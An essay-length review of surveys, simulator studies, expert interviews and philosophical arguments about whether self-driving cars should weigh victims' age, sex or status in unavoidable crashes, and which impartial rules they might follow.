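People may have liked the third option only because it did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray ran a second study with 843 Americans from an online panel. The third option now had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most people still chose it: 92.6 per cent for sex, 88.8 per cent for fitness and 84.7 per cent for status. A smaller majority, 61.1 per cent, chose it for age. When pedestrians differed in whether they had obeyed the law, 53.1 per cent of people preferred to spare those who had. This gives some support to Paulo and colleagues'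 suspicion that people give up on impartiality when a victim helped to cause the danger.

In a third study, participants judged whole cars instead of single factors. The 993 participants, again Americans from an online panel, chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One car used only structural features to make its decisions, such as which option would save more people. The other also used age, sex and status. In total, 89.9 per cent of participants chose the first car.

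The third study is good evidence that people oppose a car that considers the whole package of personal features, but it doesn't show what they would think of a car that considered only age. Anyone who wanted the car to favor children but was appalled at the idea of it favoring executives had to reject the second car.

### The dispute over wording

The Moral Machine's creators responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), published alongside the criticism. They accepted that the way people are asked can change their answers, but argued that this applied to their critics as well. In Bigman and Gray's first study, two options were worded as killing one group to save another, and the third only as treating lives equally. Awad and colleagues pointed out that the third could just as accurately have been worded as having the car "indiscriminately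 kill children and elderly people", which few would find attractive.

They noted that the second study's less flattering wording had already made a difference. On half of the questions, support for the equal option was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The criticism is fair, but the samples also changed. The first study used broadly representative samples from two countries, and the second used an American online panel. On the question about sex, support fell by only about five points, so the main finding about sex still holds.

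Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors to their site were free to ignore age. Visitors who thought that age should not count could decide every dilemma by something else, but age would have come last among the nine factors only if nearly everybody had done so. As the calculation above shows, about half of the visitors could have ignored age completely and the gap would still have been at least 0.49, provided that the rest always saved the young.

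Their better evidence came from a part of the Moral Machine that they had not published before. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The slider for age ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors who wanted equal treatment could set it in the middle. Awad and colleagues analysed the settings of 585,531 users.

These users still favoured the young, as well as humans, larger groups and pedestrians who crossed legally. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was the middle. The slider settings clearly differed from the earlier choices only on status. In the dilemmas people had favoured high-status characters, but on the sliders they asked for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias that these people would not want a car to act on.

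The sliders' starting positions may have influenced the results. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's own preference, based on his or her choices in the dilemmas, so a user who left it alone would confirm that estimate. Awad and colleagues therefore looked separately at the people who had moved each slider and found the same pattern. This does not rule out an influence, since people may move a slider and still stay close to its starting point. But people moved status to the middle despite its starting point, so the starting point probably does not explain why they kept age where it was.

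The slider results partly support both sides. Bigman and Gray were right that a forced choice can produce preferences that people reject when they can state their own view, and status is a clear example. But people still preferred to spare the young when the method allowed equal treatment and avoided Bigman and Gray's wording. The users were self-selected, however, and had just spent several minutes choosing victims, so they may have been more willing than other people to weigh one group against another.

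### When the impartial option has to name a rule

Neither side in this exchange addressed another weakness of "Treat both equally". Like impartiality in Gert's sense, it is not a decision rule, so someone can endorse it without thinking about who dies. They might change their mind if they learned that equal treatment means a coin toss between a child and an old man.

Paulo and colleagues designed their 2025 survey to remove this vagueness. They gave 102 people nine dilemmas each, all caused by faulty brakes. The possible victims were a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, or a child and an elderly person. Participants could choose to save one, save the other, or follow an impartial decision rule. Each pair appeared in three versions, where the impartial rule was to stay on course, to choose at random, or to alternate between the two kinds of victim. The researchers worded the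 alternating rule bluntly, writing that cars should take turns running over the doctor and running over the homeless person, and they mentioned killing each time.

Participants chose the impartial option 68 per cent of the time overall. They chose it 90 per cent of the time when the people differed in sex and 74 per cent when they differed in status, but only 41 per cent when they differed in age. In the other 59 per cent of age cases, they saved the young. The overall figure depends on which dilemmas the researchers included, and would have been about 82 per cent without the one about age.

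Acceptance of impartiality also depended on the decision rule. Averaged over the three pairs, 76 per cent accepted impartiality when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant random choice, and 61 per cent when it meant alternation. Every participant judged all nine dilemmas, so differences between groups of people cannot explain the gaps. Paulo and colleagues think staying on course appeals to people because it involves no deliberate decision to kill.

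If they are right, some people may have chosen to stay on course because they dislike swerving into someone, not because they wanted the car to ignore who the victims were. The option of a random choice could instead make support for impartiality look too low. A woman who wants the car to ignore status may still hate the thought of a machine tossing a coin over someone's life. If she picks a victim to avoid this, her answer counts as a preference for the doctor or the homeless person. True support for impartiality could therefore be higher or lower than the reported figures.

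Bigman and Gray's two surveys and the one by Paulo and colleagues used increasingly explicit versions of the impartial option. Support for it was lower each time, but much more so for age than for sex:

| What the impartial option told the car to do | Support for sex | Support for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally (2020, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to save and kill without considering personal features (2020, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
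| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (2025) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The rows come from different samples, and the last has only 102 people, so its results could easily be off by several points. Paulo and colleagues also warn that their result for age is hard to compare with the earlier ones. Still, the pattern makes sense if people's views on sex are more settled than their views on age. Almost everyone agrees that a car should ignore sex, so a less attractive wording changes few answers. Many people seem close to undecided about age, so a small push in either direction is enough to change their answers.

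Awad and colleagues suggest in their reply that each method may be an imperfect measure of one stable set of preferences, or that people may hold fragments of several incompatible views, with different questions bringing out different fragments. If the second explanation is right for age, even a better survey will not find a single correct percentage.

People also react to a policy differently from how they choose one. In a 2021 study summarised by Paulo and colleagues, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that participants felt moral outrage at cars programmed to deliberately kill members of a particular group, such as the elderly or the young, even when the victims were not from the group they favoured. Cars that chose their victims at random provoked less outrage. The same year, Anja Bodenschatz, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz reported similar support for random outcomes, including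 when participants had something real at stake.

De Freitas and Cikara interpreted their result as a preference for randomness. Paulo and colleagues think people accepted random choice because it was the only impartial option. Their own survey supports this, since staying on course was more popular than choosing at random. The outrage results, unlike the percentages, suggest that a person may want the car to save the child and still be angry at a company that programmed it to kill old people.

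Awad and colleagues, by contrast, had predicted a strong backlash on the day that a self-driving car sacrifices a child. Both predictions could be true, because people might resent a rule that targets the old when they read about it but still be angry at an impartial rule when they see a photograph of the child it killed.

### Does it matter how real the crash feels?

Clicking on a drawing is very different from driving a car. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested whether people choose differently when the crash seems more real. In their first study, 43 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and 42 used an ordinary monitor. Everyone judged some dilemmas from the driver's seat in a three-dimensional street and others as text on a grey background. The headset group had about four seconds to choose a lane, while the monitor group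 had no time limit. A second study put 93 people in headsets and sometimes gave them only between one and two seconds to choose.

The presentation barely affected the results. Across both studies, participants saved children in about 90 per cent of cases, women in about 60 per cent and the elderly in about 10 per cent. In the first study, participants slightly preferred staying in lane, but this effect was small compared with those of age and sex.

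Extreme time pressure weakened the preference for the young. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether this was because people had less time to weigh the victims or because they misjudged someone's age or pressed the wrong button. In the second study, elderly people also fared better in the realistic street than in the text, but some participants had trouble telling them from younger adults in the street.

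This stability is surprising because virtual reality changes some moral choices a great deal. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including an experiment on pushing someone off a bridge to save five others. In virtual reality 70 per cent pushed, but only 20 per cent endorsed doing so in a survey. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that choices in traffic dilemmas change less because they mostly involve comparing victims, whereas classic thought experiments set one moral principle against another.

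The preference for children appears throughout the driving studies in the review. In one study with 189 participants, people saved children over adults about 90 per cent of the time and over the elderly about 91 per cent. Many were willing to die to save a group of five to seven pedestrians.

A smaller study in the same review is a reason not to infer moral preferences from fast reactions. Its 32 drivers had two seconds to react and poor visibility. Only 43 per cent avoided five pedestrians when the alternative was hitting one, and only 62.5 per cent avoided the five when the alternative was an empty path. The drivers who hit five people despite the empty path didn't do so because they wanted to, but because they failed to look or steer in time.

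Simulator studies do not settle the argument between Bigman and Gray and their critics, because the participants had to hit one person or the other and could not tell the car to ignore age. Sütfeld and colleagues measured how much each participant tended to give socially approved answers, and found at most small effects on the choices. This finding does not rule out the suspicion that people ask for equal treatment to look good, because these participants could not ask for it.

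### What the people who make the cars think

All of these experiments told participants how the victims differed, and asking about a victim's sex encourages people to consider it. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, took another approach in interviews with 46 experts. Thirty-three had worked directly on developing self-driving cars, ten had related experience in automation or traffic control, and three worked for regulators.

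In the first case, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers described neither pedestrian and asked the experts what they would want to know before programming the car. In the second, a boulder falls into the road, and the car can either hit it, killing the car's occupant, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, such as by adding people, altering someone's age or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see whether the experts would change their minds.

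Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake. Ten gave great weight to obeying the rules of the road, and ten to who was responsible for the risk. Some of the latter thought that the occupant, unlike the pedestrian, had accepted the danger by getting into the car. Three wanted the car to protect its occupants in all circumstances.

Only five interviewees raised the victims' character or their value to other people. One asked "how valuable are they to society?" and another would rather hit the murderer Charles Manson than Nelson Mandela. Six experts avoided the dilemma. Age did not emerge as a separate theme, even though the interviewers sometimes changed the ages in the dilemma.

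These numbers can't be read as votes, because the experts got different follow-up questions, each could give several reasons, and nearly all worked in Western countries. Milford and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews cannot be used to rank one consideration above another. An expert who never mentioned people's sex may also have not thought of it, rather than wanting the car to ignore it.

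The open question is still valuable because the experts chose which features to raise. Most of these concerned the situation or people's conduct, and very few concerned who the people were. The experts disagreed about rule-breaking, as Bigman and Gray's participants had. One expert would have the car hit whoever was in the road illegally, while another thought the idea of jaywalking was unethical because it takes public space away from people.

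### Why age is the exception

Bigman and Gray attribute the Moral Machine's unequal results to its forced choice, which gave people no way to ask for equality. They add that people who implicitly favour some groups often openly support equality. This fits the results for status, since Moral Machine users saved executives in the dilemmas and then set the slider to equal treatment. It does not fit age, because many people still favour the young when they can ask for equality. They are not ashamed of this preference and apparently do not regard it as a prejudice.

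People may favour the young because the young have more years to lose. If that were the only reason, people should save a child over an elderly person much more often than over a middle-aged adult, who has decades left. In the simulator study with 189 people, the two rates were almost the same, at 91 and 90 per cent. This suggests that people give children a special priority that does not depend on years left, but the evidence is not conclusive because rates this close to 100 per cent leave little room for a difference to appear. Sütfeld and colleagues found that people favoured children over non-elderly adults, and those adults over the elderly. A special concern for children cannot explain the second preference.

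Two other findings in Pucci and Gagliardi's review point towards a wish to protect people who seem vulnerable. Participants in the 189-person study were also inclined to spare someone who was kneeling, which may have signalled a need for protection. In another driving experiment, researchers first prompted some participants to feel the kind of care that parents feel. These participants hit the child less often than others did when they had to decide quickly, but the difference disappeared when they had more time. People who prefer to spare children may therefore be reacting to a child's helplessness rather than judging that her life is worth more. Whether either reason could justify a rule for cars is a separate question. The preference for the young was also weaker in the Eastern cluster, which is a reason not to assume that everyone feels it equally.

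The surveys that offered an impartial option cannot separate these explanations, because their question about age set a child against an elderly person. People who rejected impartiality may have wanted to protect the child, to give the old lower priority, or both. They did not have to choose between a woman of thirty and a woman of fifty. A carmaker who took their answers as permission to favour the younger person in every crash would be going well beyond what they said.

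## Should people's intuitions become rules for machines?

A carmaker that knows whom most people would spare in a crash must still decide whether and how its cars should use that knowledge. Some computer scientists have built software that would let a car act on these preferences. Several philosophers and lawyers want to exclude them entirely, and others would allow only those that pass a moral test. The dispute depends largely on whether a common intuition about a crash is evidence of what the car ought to do.

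### Letting a model of the voters decide

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) wanted a car to choose what the public would vote for. A crash leaves no time to hold a vote, so their software predicts the result from choices people have already made.

They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine site. The software describes each possible outcome as a list of 23 numbers, x, which records how many men, women, doctors, dogs and so on it involves, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. For each voter i, it estimates a matching list of weights, βᵢ, from that voter's choices. The value of an outcome to the voter is the weighted sum βᵢ · x, and the chance that he or she prefers outcome x to outcome z is

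P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

The function Φ turns a difference in value into a probability, which is 1/2 when the two values are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

The software then averages the weights of all N voters:

β̄ = (1/N) Σ βᵢ

In a crash, the car would calculate β̄ · x for each manoeuvre, using the voters' average weights, and choose the manoeuvre with the highest value. Suppose three voters all give an adult a weight of 1 but give a child weights of 1, 1.3 and 1.6. The average for a child is 1.3, so the car spares one child rather than one adult, but two adults rather than one child. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, within their model, the option with the highest average value is a winner under all the common voting rules, so nobody has to decide which of those rules is best.

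The averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote in 98.2 per cent of test cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. But the simulated voters were the individual models, so the test does not show that real people would agree with the car. Each visitor had made only about 14 choices. When the researchers tested the method on artificial voters whose true weights they knew, 30 choices per voter gave the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time.

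The vote is meant as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical solution and the law does not settle the choice. A country could therefore ban sex as a factor in these decisions and leave the rest to the voting system.

Computer scientists call this approach virtual democracy and are still developing it. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes one model per country instead of one per person, and tests voting rules meant to give each group of voters its fair share of decisions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters. If each country has one vote, someone in a small country has far more influence than someone in India.

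Plain averaging is unfair to minorities, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed with a simplified population of two groups. Everyone within a group has the same weights, and α is the minority's share of the population. The angle φ between the two lists of weights measures how much the groups disagree, from 0° for complete agreement to 180° for complete opposition. The averaged list then lies at an angle ψ from the majority's, where

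tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and the minority gets its way in a fraction ψ/φ of the disputed cases. A minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of them when φ is 90°, but only about 13 per cent when φ is 150°. Its share shrinks as the disagreement grows, which is when a fair share matters most.

These figures depend on everyone answering honestly. The majority can do much better by exaggerating its preferences to cancel out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues found that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. A million strangers would struggle to coordinate like this, though an organised campaign might manage it. One remedy is to draw a voter at random for each decision and follow that person's weights. This gives each group its proportional share of decisions and no reason to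 lie, but some decisions will eventually follow a bigoted voter's weights.

Averaging can also let a few voters make the car partial. Suppose 98 voters in 100 think that sex should not count, so they give men and women equal weights. The other two give women slightly more weight, so the average favours women slightly. In a choice between one man and one woman who are otherwise alike, the car would spare the woman every time because of those two voters. The other 98 have no way to vote for leaving sex out, because their equal weights have the same effect on the choice as abstentions.

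### Why the public might have a say

The best argument for such a system is that moral philosophers have disagreed for centuries and the car has to do something. Because even ethicists cannot agree on the right principles, Noothigattu and colleagues propose approximating them by combining people's opinions. They also quote an earlier paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who suggested that the combined view may be morally better than any one person's because individual mistakes cancel out.

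Averaging people's judgments cancels out their mistakes only if the mistakes lie in different directions. One voter's bias toward the young may offset another's bias toward the old, but a prejudice shared by a million voters will remain in the average. Hardly any ethicists would defend a car that preferred one sex for its own sake, so their disagreement about other questions is no reason to put this one to a vote.

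Another argument concerns public acceptance. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, point out that public anger could delay self-driving cars, which could prevent many deaths. They expect the same rule to anger people in some countries but not in others. For example, a car that put jaywalkers at greater risk to protect people crossing legally might be acceptable in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain.

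It is hard to tell from a survey what people will accept. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, cite earlier work by members of the Moral Machine team in which 76 per cent of participants preferred cars that save the most lives, but the same participants would rather buy a car that protected its passengers. A government that wanted to satisfy the public would have to choose between what people approve of and what they would buy. The need for public acceptance is a reason to find out what people think, but a government that knows this may still decide to explain an unpopular rule instead of changing it.

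Awad and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, write that policy experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs. They want the experts to know what the public prefers so that the experts can use those preferences as a tie-breaker or prepare for resistance. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article, members of the team also write that nobody should translate the preferences directly into policy or code.

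Awad and colleagues give an example that suits this modest role. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for self-driving cars would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, while another would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both reduce deaths from 100 to 20, and experts could reasonably disagree about which is fairer. The choice depends on where people are on the road, not on their age or sex, so asking the public seems much less troubling.

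Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, reject the defence that the project was only meant to start a conversation. They point out that team members helped build the voting system and wrote that it could, arguably, make "credible" decisions. This is a fair point, since Awad, Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan worked on both papers. But the paper on the voting system also calls it a proof of concept and asks whether "gender and profession" should determine who lives.

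Furey and Hill also object to the data. Relatives of one of them disagreed about whether a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor or a patient, and judged the case differently as a result. Their complaint that the project did not control for the order of the dilemmas is weaker, because Awad and colleagues report varying the order between sessions. This should remove most of the order's effect from the averages, though not from the model of any single voter.

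### From popularity to permission

Wright, who bases her own answer on Kant's theory of law, raises two objections to programming the majority's preferences into cars. The first is that majorities can be wrong, as they were in Nazi Germany and the slave-owning American South. The second is that even when a majority is right, its rule is legitimate in a democracy only if it respects freedom and equality and operates through safeguards such as elected representatives, separate branches of government and fair legal procedures. An online survey has none of these safeguards, so an old man endangered by a car that followed its results could not vote out the people who ran it or ask a court to overturn the outcome.

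A defender of the voting system could answer the objection about safeguards by proposing that a parliament debate and adopt the averaged weights. The old man would then have representatives and courts. But he could still argue that the rule was wrong or that it denied his equality, and the rule's popularity would not refute either argument.

The philosopher John Harris is much harsher. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) sets out his case and responds to it. Harris compares the Moral Machine to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. He especially rejects the idea that popularity makes a choice permissible, since many people preferring that someone die does not entitle anyone to kill him.

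Harris illustrates this with an English case from 1884. Two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy, who was in a coma, to save themselves and a third man. The killing saved more lives than it took, but the sailors still faced a murder charge. In a much later case, doctors in Manchester went through a long legal process before they separated conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die. Harris thinks it naive to settle such matters in advance with quick answers to something like a computer game.

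Paulo and colleagues reply that law changes, that legislators may consider what the public wants when they change it, and that the sailors, unlike a regulator, acted in an emergency. They add that philosophers, like majorities, are sometimes wrong. These replies show that it is worth asking the public, but not that a rule is permissible because it is popular. Paulo and colleagues also accept that new laws must respect constitutional rights and that we need some way to dismiss a majority that wants to sacrifice a minority.

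Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's life, with narrow exceptions such as defence against unlawful violence. Article 14 requires states to secure the Convention's rights without discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, birth or "other status". Critics of the Moral Machine argue that a state could not let cars always hit the old person, or always hit the child, without violating that whole group's right to life. They say such a program would leave one group no chance of being spared, when each potential victim would otherwise have an even chance.

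The part about chances is not quite right, because a car that always stayed on course would give the person ahead no chance either. The argument works better when applied to groups. Anyone may happen to be standing ahead of the car, but a rule against the old would disadvantage the same people wherever they went. The argument is also clearer for sex and race, which Article 14 names, than for age, which has to come under "other status".

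A carmaker could not rely on a survey in court either, at least under the ordinary law of negligence. Judges ask whether the defendant behaved as a reasonable person would. In *Healthcare at Home v The Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court held that this is a legal standard, so it cannot be established by calling ordinary people to testify about what they would have done. If a car killed a child because most survey respondents had preferred to spare the old, the maker could hardly defend itself by citing their answers. A statute could change this, but legislators would then have to justify the rule themselves.

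### The question the experiment left out

Race is a good test of all these positions. The Moral Machine left it out, so nobody knows how its visitors would have chosen. Savulescu and colleagues note that smaller studies have found that people favour compatriots over foreigners and, in some cases, discriminate by race, class or disability. Almost everyone would agree with Bigman and Gray that cars should not act on a racial preference, however strong it was.

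This is a problem for anyone who thinks popularity alone can justify a preference. On that view, the only objection to a racial preference would be that most people do not yet support it. Anyone who would reject a racial preference even if it were popular must already accept a principle that overrides majority opinion, and then has to explain why that principle does not also rule out preferences based on sex or status.

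Defenders of the voting system can say that the law would exclude race before any vote took place. This answer is reasonable and fits the design of Noothigattu and colleagues, but it gives the votes authority only within limits that the voters did not set. The experiment's designers had also made a moral choice before anyone took part, by including sex as a factor and leaving out race.

The racial example does not show that public preferences are worthless, however. Most people also want cars to spare humans rather than pets, and nobody concludes from the racial example that this preference is a prejudice. We need some way to distinguish prejudices from other preferences.

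### Filtering the preferences

Savulescu and colleagues propose a method for this, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. They adapted it from the political philosopher John Rawls. In Rawls's version, a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and revises both until they fit together. In the collective version, the public supplies the judgements, and policymakers compare them with several moral theories. The policymakers only need a policy they can defend, so they don't try to decide which theory is true.

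Researchers first screen the data by discarding preferences that depend on wording, question order or passing moods, and by checking that respondents understood the question, had time to think and represent the whole population. They then test the remaining preferences against theories that philosophers take seriously. Each theory that fits a preference adds support for it, and policymakers should drop a preference that most reasonable theories count against, even if it is very popular. Citizens' juries and then policymakers discuss the results, and the policy goes through the normal democratic process. Once the cars are on the road, auditors check whether the cars' behavior still makes moral sense.

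Savulescu and colleagues apply this method to preferences about number, age, sex and disability. A preference based on sex fails because Kantians, utilitarians and contractualists all reject it. Contractualists ask what rules people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. We can test the preference for high-status people with the same method.

The preference for saving people of higher status does badly at the screening stage. It is not robust, because the Moral Machine's visitors dropped it when they could state their own view with a slider. If it passed anyway, Kantians would reject it because they hold that a person's dignity does not depend on status. Contractualists would probably reject it too, since people who might turn out to be homeless would not agree to a rule that added a greater risk of death to their other disadvantages. Utilitarians might accept it, depending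 on the rule's consequences. Policymakers would still drop it, mainly because it is not robust.

The preference for the young is harder to dismiss. Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine data fairly robust, partly because pictures and written descriptions produced the same results. The slider results support this view, but answers about age shifted with the wording of the impartial option. Someone screening intuitions strictly might therefore ask for better data first.

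Ethical theories disagree about whether age should count. On the Kantian view that Savulescu and colleagues describe, it may not count at all. Utilitarians favour the young, and contractualists plausibly agree. Savulescu and colleagues also draw on a study in which participants chose which of two infants should get scarce intensive care. Participants favoured the infant with the longer life expectancy when the difference was large, but mostly preferred to toss a coin when it was small, such as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that we might save a child of ten rather than a person of eighty, but toss a coin between a child of ten and someone of twenty.

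They admit to having no ready method for handling a preference that some moral theories support and others reject. Counting the theories on each side would not help much. Utilitarians and contractualists often reach the same answer because both consider how much each person stands to lose, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. A Kantian will also object that a person does not lose their claim to equal treatment because two theories disagree with a third. Whoever chooses which theories to count also has a good deal of influence over the result.

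The method can still separate a prejudice from a preference that deserves an argument. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a population that is 70 per cent elderly, where the majority votes for cars to spare the elderly. Those voters would be shifting danger onto a minority for their own benefit. If they voted to spare the young instead, they would be accepting the danger themselves, and their vote would deserve more weight, although it would still bind the elderly people who had voted the other way.

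### When is an intuition evidence?

Savulescu and colleagues assume that an intuition can give us some reason to believe a moral claim, unless we trace the intuition to prejudice or bias. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, thinks it would be best to forget all our intuitions about particular cases, because they probably come from discarded religions, distorted views of sex, or customs that helped groups survive in the distant past.

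A debunking argument discredits a belief by explaining where it came from. Suppose growing up among people who treated the poor as less important led someone to think that a car should spare the executive. They would believe this whether or not it was true, so their believing it is no evidence for it. The argument removes the support that the intuition seemed to provide, but it doesn't prove the belief false, since they could still have a good reason that they haven't mentioned.

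The link between economic inequality and the preference for high status is some evidence that people absorb the hierarchy around them. But a correlation between countries does not show why any individual chose as she did.

In the intensive-care study, participants always favoured the infant without a disability, even when the disability was mild. Savulescu and colleagues discuss other research, which found that most people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and that disabled people often report being very satisfied with their lives. If participants had this preference because they believed that disabled people's lives go badly, and that belief is often mistaken, the preference is a much weaker basis for a rule.

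The preference for the young is harder to debunk. Humans may have evolved to protect children, but that alone does not discredit the preference, because children are vulnerable and a child who dies loses many years of life. An explanation discredits an intuition only if it traces the intuition to a cause, such as a general contempt for old people, that has nothing to do with any good reason for it. Researchers have not established how much of the preference comes from contempt and how much from concern for children.

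A defender of public preferences can turn the debunking argument against the Kantian. The belief that all persons have equal worth is also partly an intuition. People in many societies thought it obviously false, and someone raised in one of them would probably have agreed. If coming from a particular upbringing is enough to discredit a belief, then the argument discredits equal worth and Singer's own view that everyone's suffering matters equally, as well as the preference for executives.

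This reply works against anyone who wants to throw out every intuition. As Savulescu and colleagues say, many moral theories, arguably all, rest on intuitions somewhere. Relying on philosophers does not avoid the problem. Paulo and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found no sign that philosophical expertise protects people from the effects of order and wording. The study concerned verdicts about cases, though, and other people can check a philosopher's argument.

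But equal worth is supported by more than a feeling. Kant offered an argument for it, which has gaps but which critics can examine. Equal worth also explains why slavery was wrong and why a racist car would be wrong, two judgements that hardly anyone would give up. The preference for executives explains nothing comparable. And people often came to accept equality even though they lost privileges as a result, so it is harder to explain away as a belief that merely suited them.

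None of this would convince someone who rejected equality from the start, but few people who want cars to use public preferences reject it. Appealing to equal worth is therefore enough for the argument about sex and status. But many people who believe in equal worth still want the car to save the child, so the appeal does not show that their preference about age is a mistake.

### Does disagreement between cultures matter?

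Preferences differed between the Moral Machine's Western, Eastern and Southern clusters of countries, which might seem to count against any universal rule. If people in Japan and Colombia want different things, a single rule might impose one culture's morality on the others.

Countries differ less than this suggests. Awad and colleagues found that most countries agreed on the direction of each preference and differed mainly in its strength. The strength makes no difference when the car chooses between one child and one old person, because even a weak preference for the young would decide the case. It matters when two preferences conflict, such as sparing the young and sparing more people. If an old person has a weight of 1 and a child a weight of 1.5, the car spares two old people rather than one child, but if the child's weight is 2.5, it spares the child.

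Agreement between cultures is evidence too, and it doesn't always favour impartiality. Savulescu and colleagues think an intuition gains support when people from different cultures share it, as long as nobody has shown it to be biased. On this view, the widespread preference for the young has some support. But agreement counts for less when a common prejudice could explain it, as with the belief, held in very different societies for much of history, that women should be subordinate to men.

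A relativist would say that these comparisons miss the point, because the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs and practices of a particular group. Paulo and colleagues note that relativism is a more serious position than people often assume, and that it would make it easier to give public preferences moral weight. But relativism would not require a carmaker to average a country's survey answers, because a society's morality also includes its constitution and its considered views about equality, which may conflict with those answers. It is also unclear whose morality should apply when a Japanese tourist crosses a street in Bogotá.

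Disagreement is a bigger problem for a rule that ranks people than for one that ignores a feature such as sex. To rank people, a carmaker needs to know how much more a child counts than an old man, and people in different clusters disagree about that. A rule that ignores sex doesn't require agreement on any number. But ignoring age would conflict with a preference that is common in all three clusters, so a government that wanted cars to ignore it could not claim to be merely staying neutral between cultures.

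## What should the car do once it ignores who people are?

A law requiring carmakers to ignore age, sex and status would end the argument over whether those traits should count, but it would not determine what the car should do. Suppose the brakes fail with three people ahead and one at the roadside, and anyone the car hits will die. An impartial car could still stay on course and kill three, or swerve and kill one.

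### Five rules for one crash

The survey by Paulo and colleagues includes three impartial rules: staying on course, choosing at random and alternating. They also mention saving as many lives as possible, and even always swerving right, as impartial rules. Philosophers who write about rescues have added a lottery weighted by group size, which gives a larger group a better chance of being saved without guaranteeing it.

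The rules differ in how likely they make it that the car stays on course. If that probability is s, each of the three people ahead survives with probability 1 − s, the person at the side survives with probability s, and the expected number of deaths is

3s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 2s

| Rule | s | Expected deaths | Survival chance of each of the three | Survival chance of the one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
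| Coin toss | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alternate between staying and swerving | 1/2 on average | 2 on average | 1/2 on average | 1/2 on average |
| Lottery weighted by numbers | 1/4 | 1.5 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Fewest deaths | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a thousand crashes like this one, cars that always stayed on course would kill 3,000 people, and cars that minimised deaths would kill 1,000. Cars that used the weighted lottery would give the person at the side some chance of surviving, but they would kill about 1,500 people, 500 more than cars that minimised deaths.

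Staying on course does worst here only because the larger group is ahead. With one person ahead and three at the side, it would kill one. If the larger group were ahead as often as at the side, staying on course would kill two people on average, the same as flipping a coin.

Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules in the survey, but Wright gives a good reason to doubt that it is innocent. If nobody were at the roadside, a driver who could safely steer around three people but drove into them would clearly breach his duty of care. He already has that duty before anyone appears at the roadside, so he cannot escape it by describing his failure to steer as an omission. Paulo and colleagues add that the rule is impartial but not equal in any richer sense, because the people ahead get neither an equal outcome nor an equal chance.

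Alternation has the same average results as a coin toss, but cars would have to share a record of past crashes, and anyone who could read the record would know whom the next car was going to kill. Cars can ignore personal features if they alternate between staying and swerving, but not if they alternate between doctors and homeless people, as in one version of the survey, because they would then have to recognise who is a doctor.

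Some crashes need a combination of rules. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, swerve right and kill only the mother, or drive on and kill both. A rule to save the most lives requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine which way. Choosing randomly among all three options would kill both a third of the time. The obvious solution is to rule out driving on and then choose randomly between left and right.

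Hardly anyone would object to this combination, because swerving is better for one of the two people and worse for neither. The crash with three people ahead is harder, because swerving is better for them but worse for the person at the side.

### Do three people count for more than one?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that anyone has a duty to save a larger group merely because it is larger. He borrowed a case from Foot in which you own a limited supply of a drug. One patient will die without all of it, while five others need only a fifth each. If all six are strangers to you, Taurek would have you toss a coin to give each an even chance.

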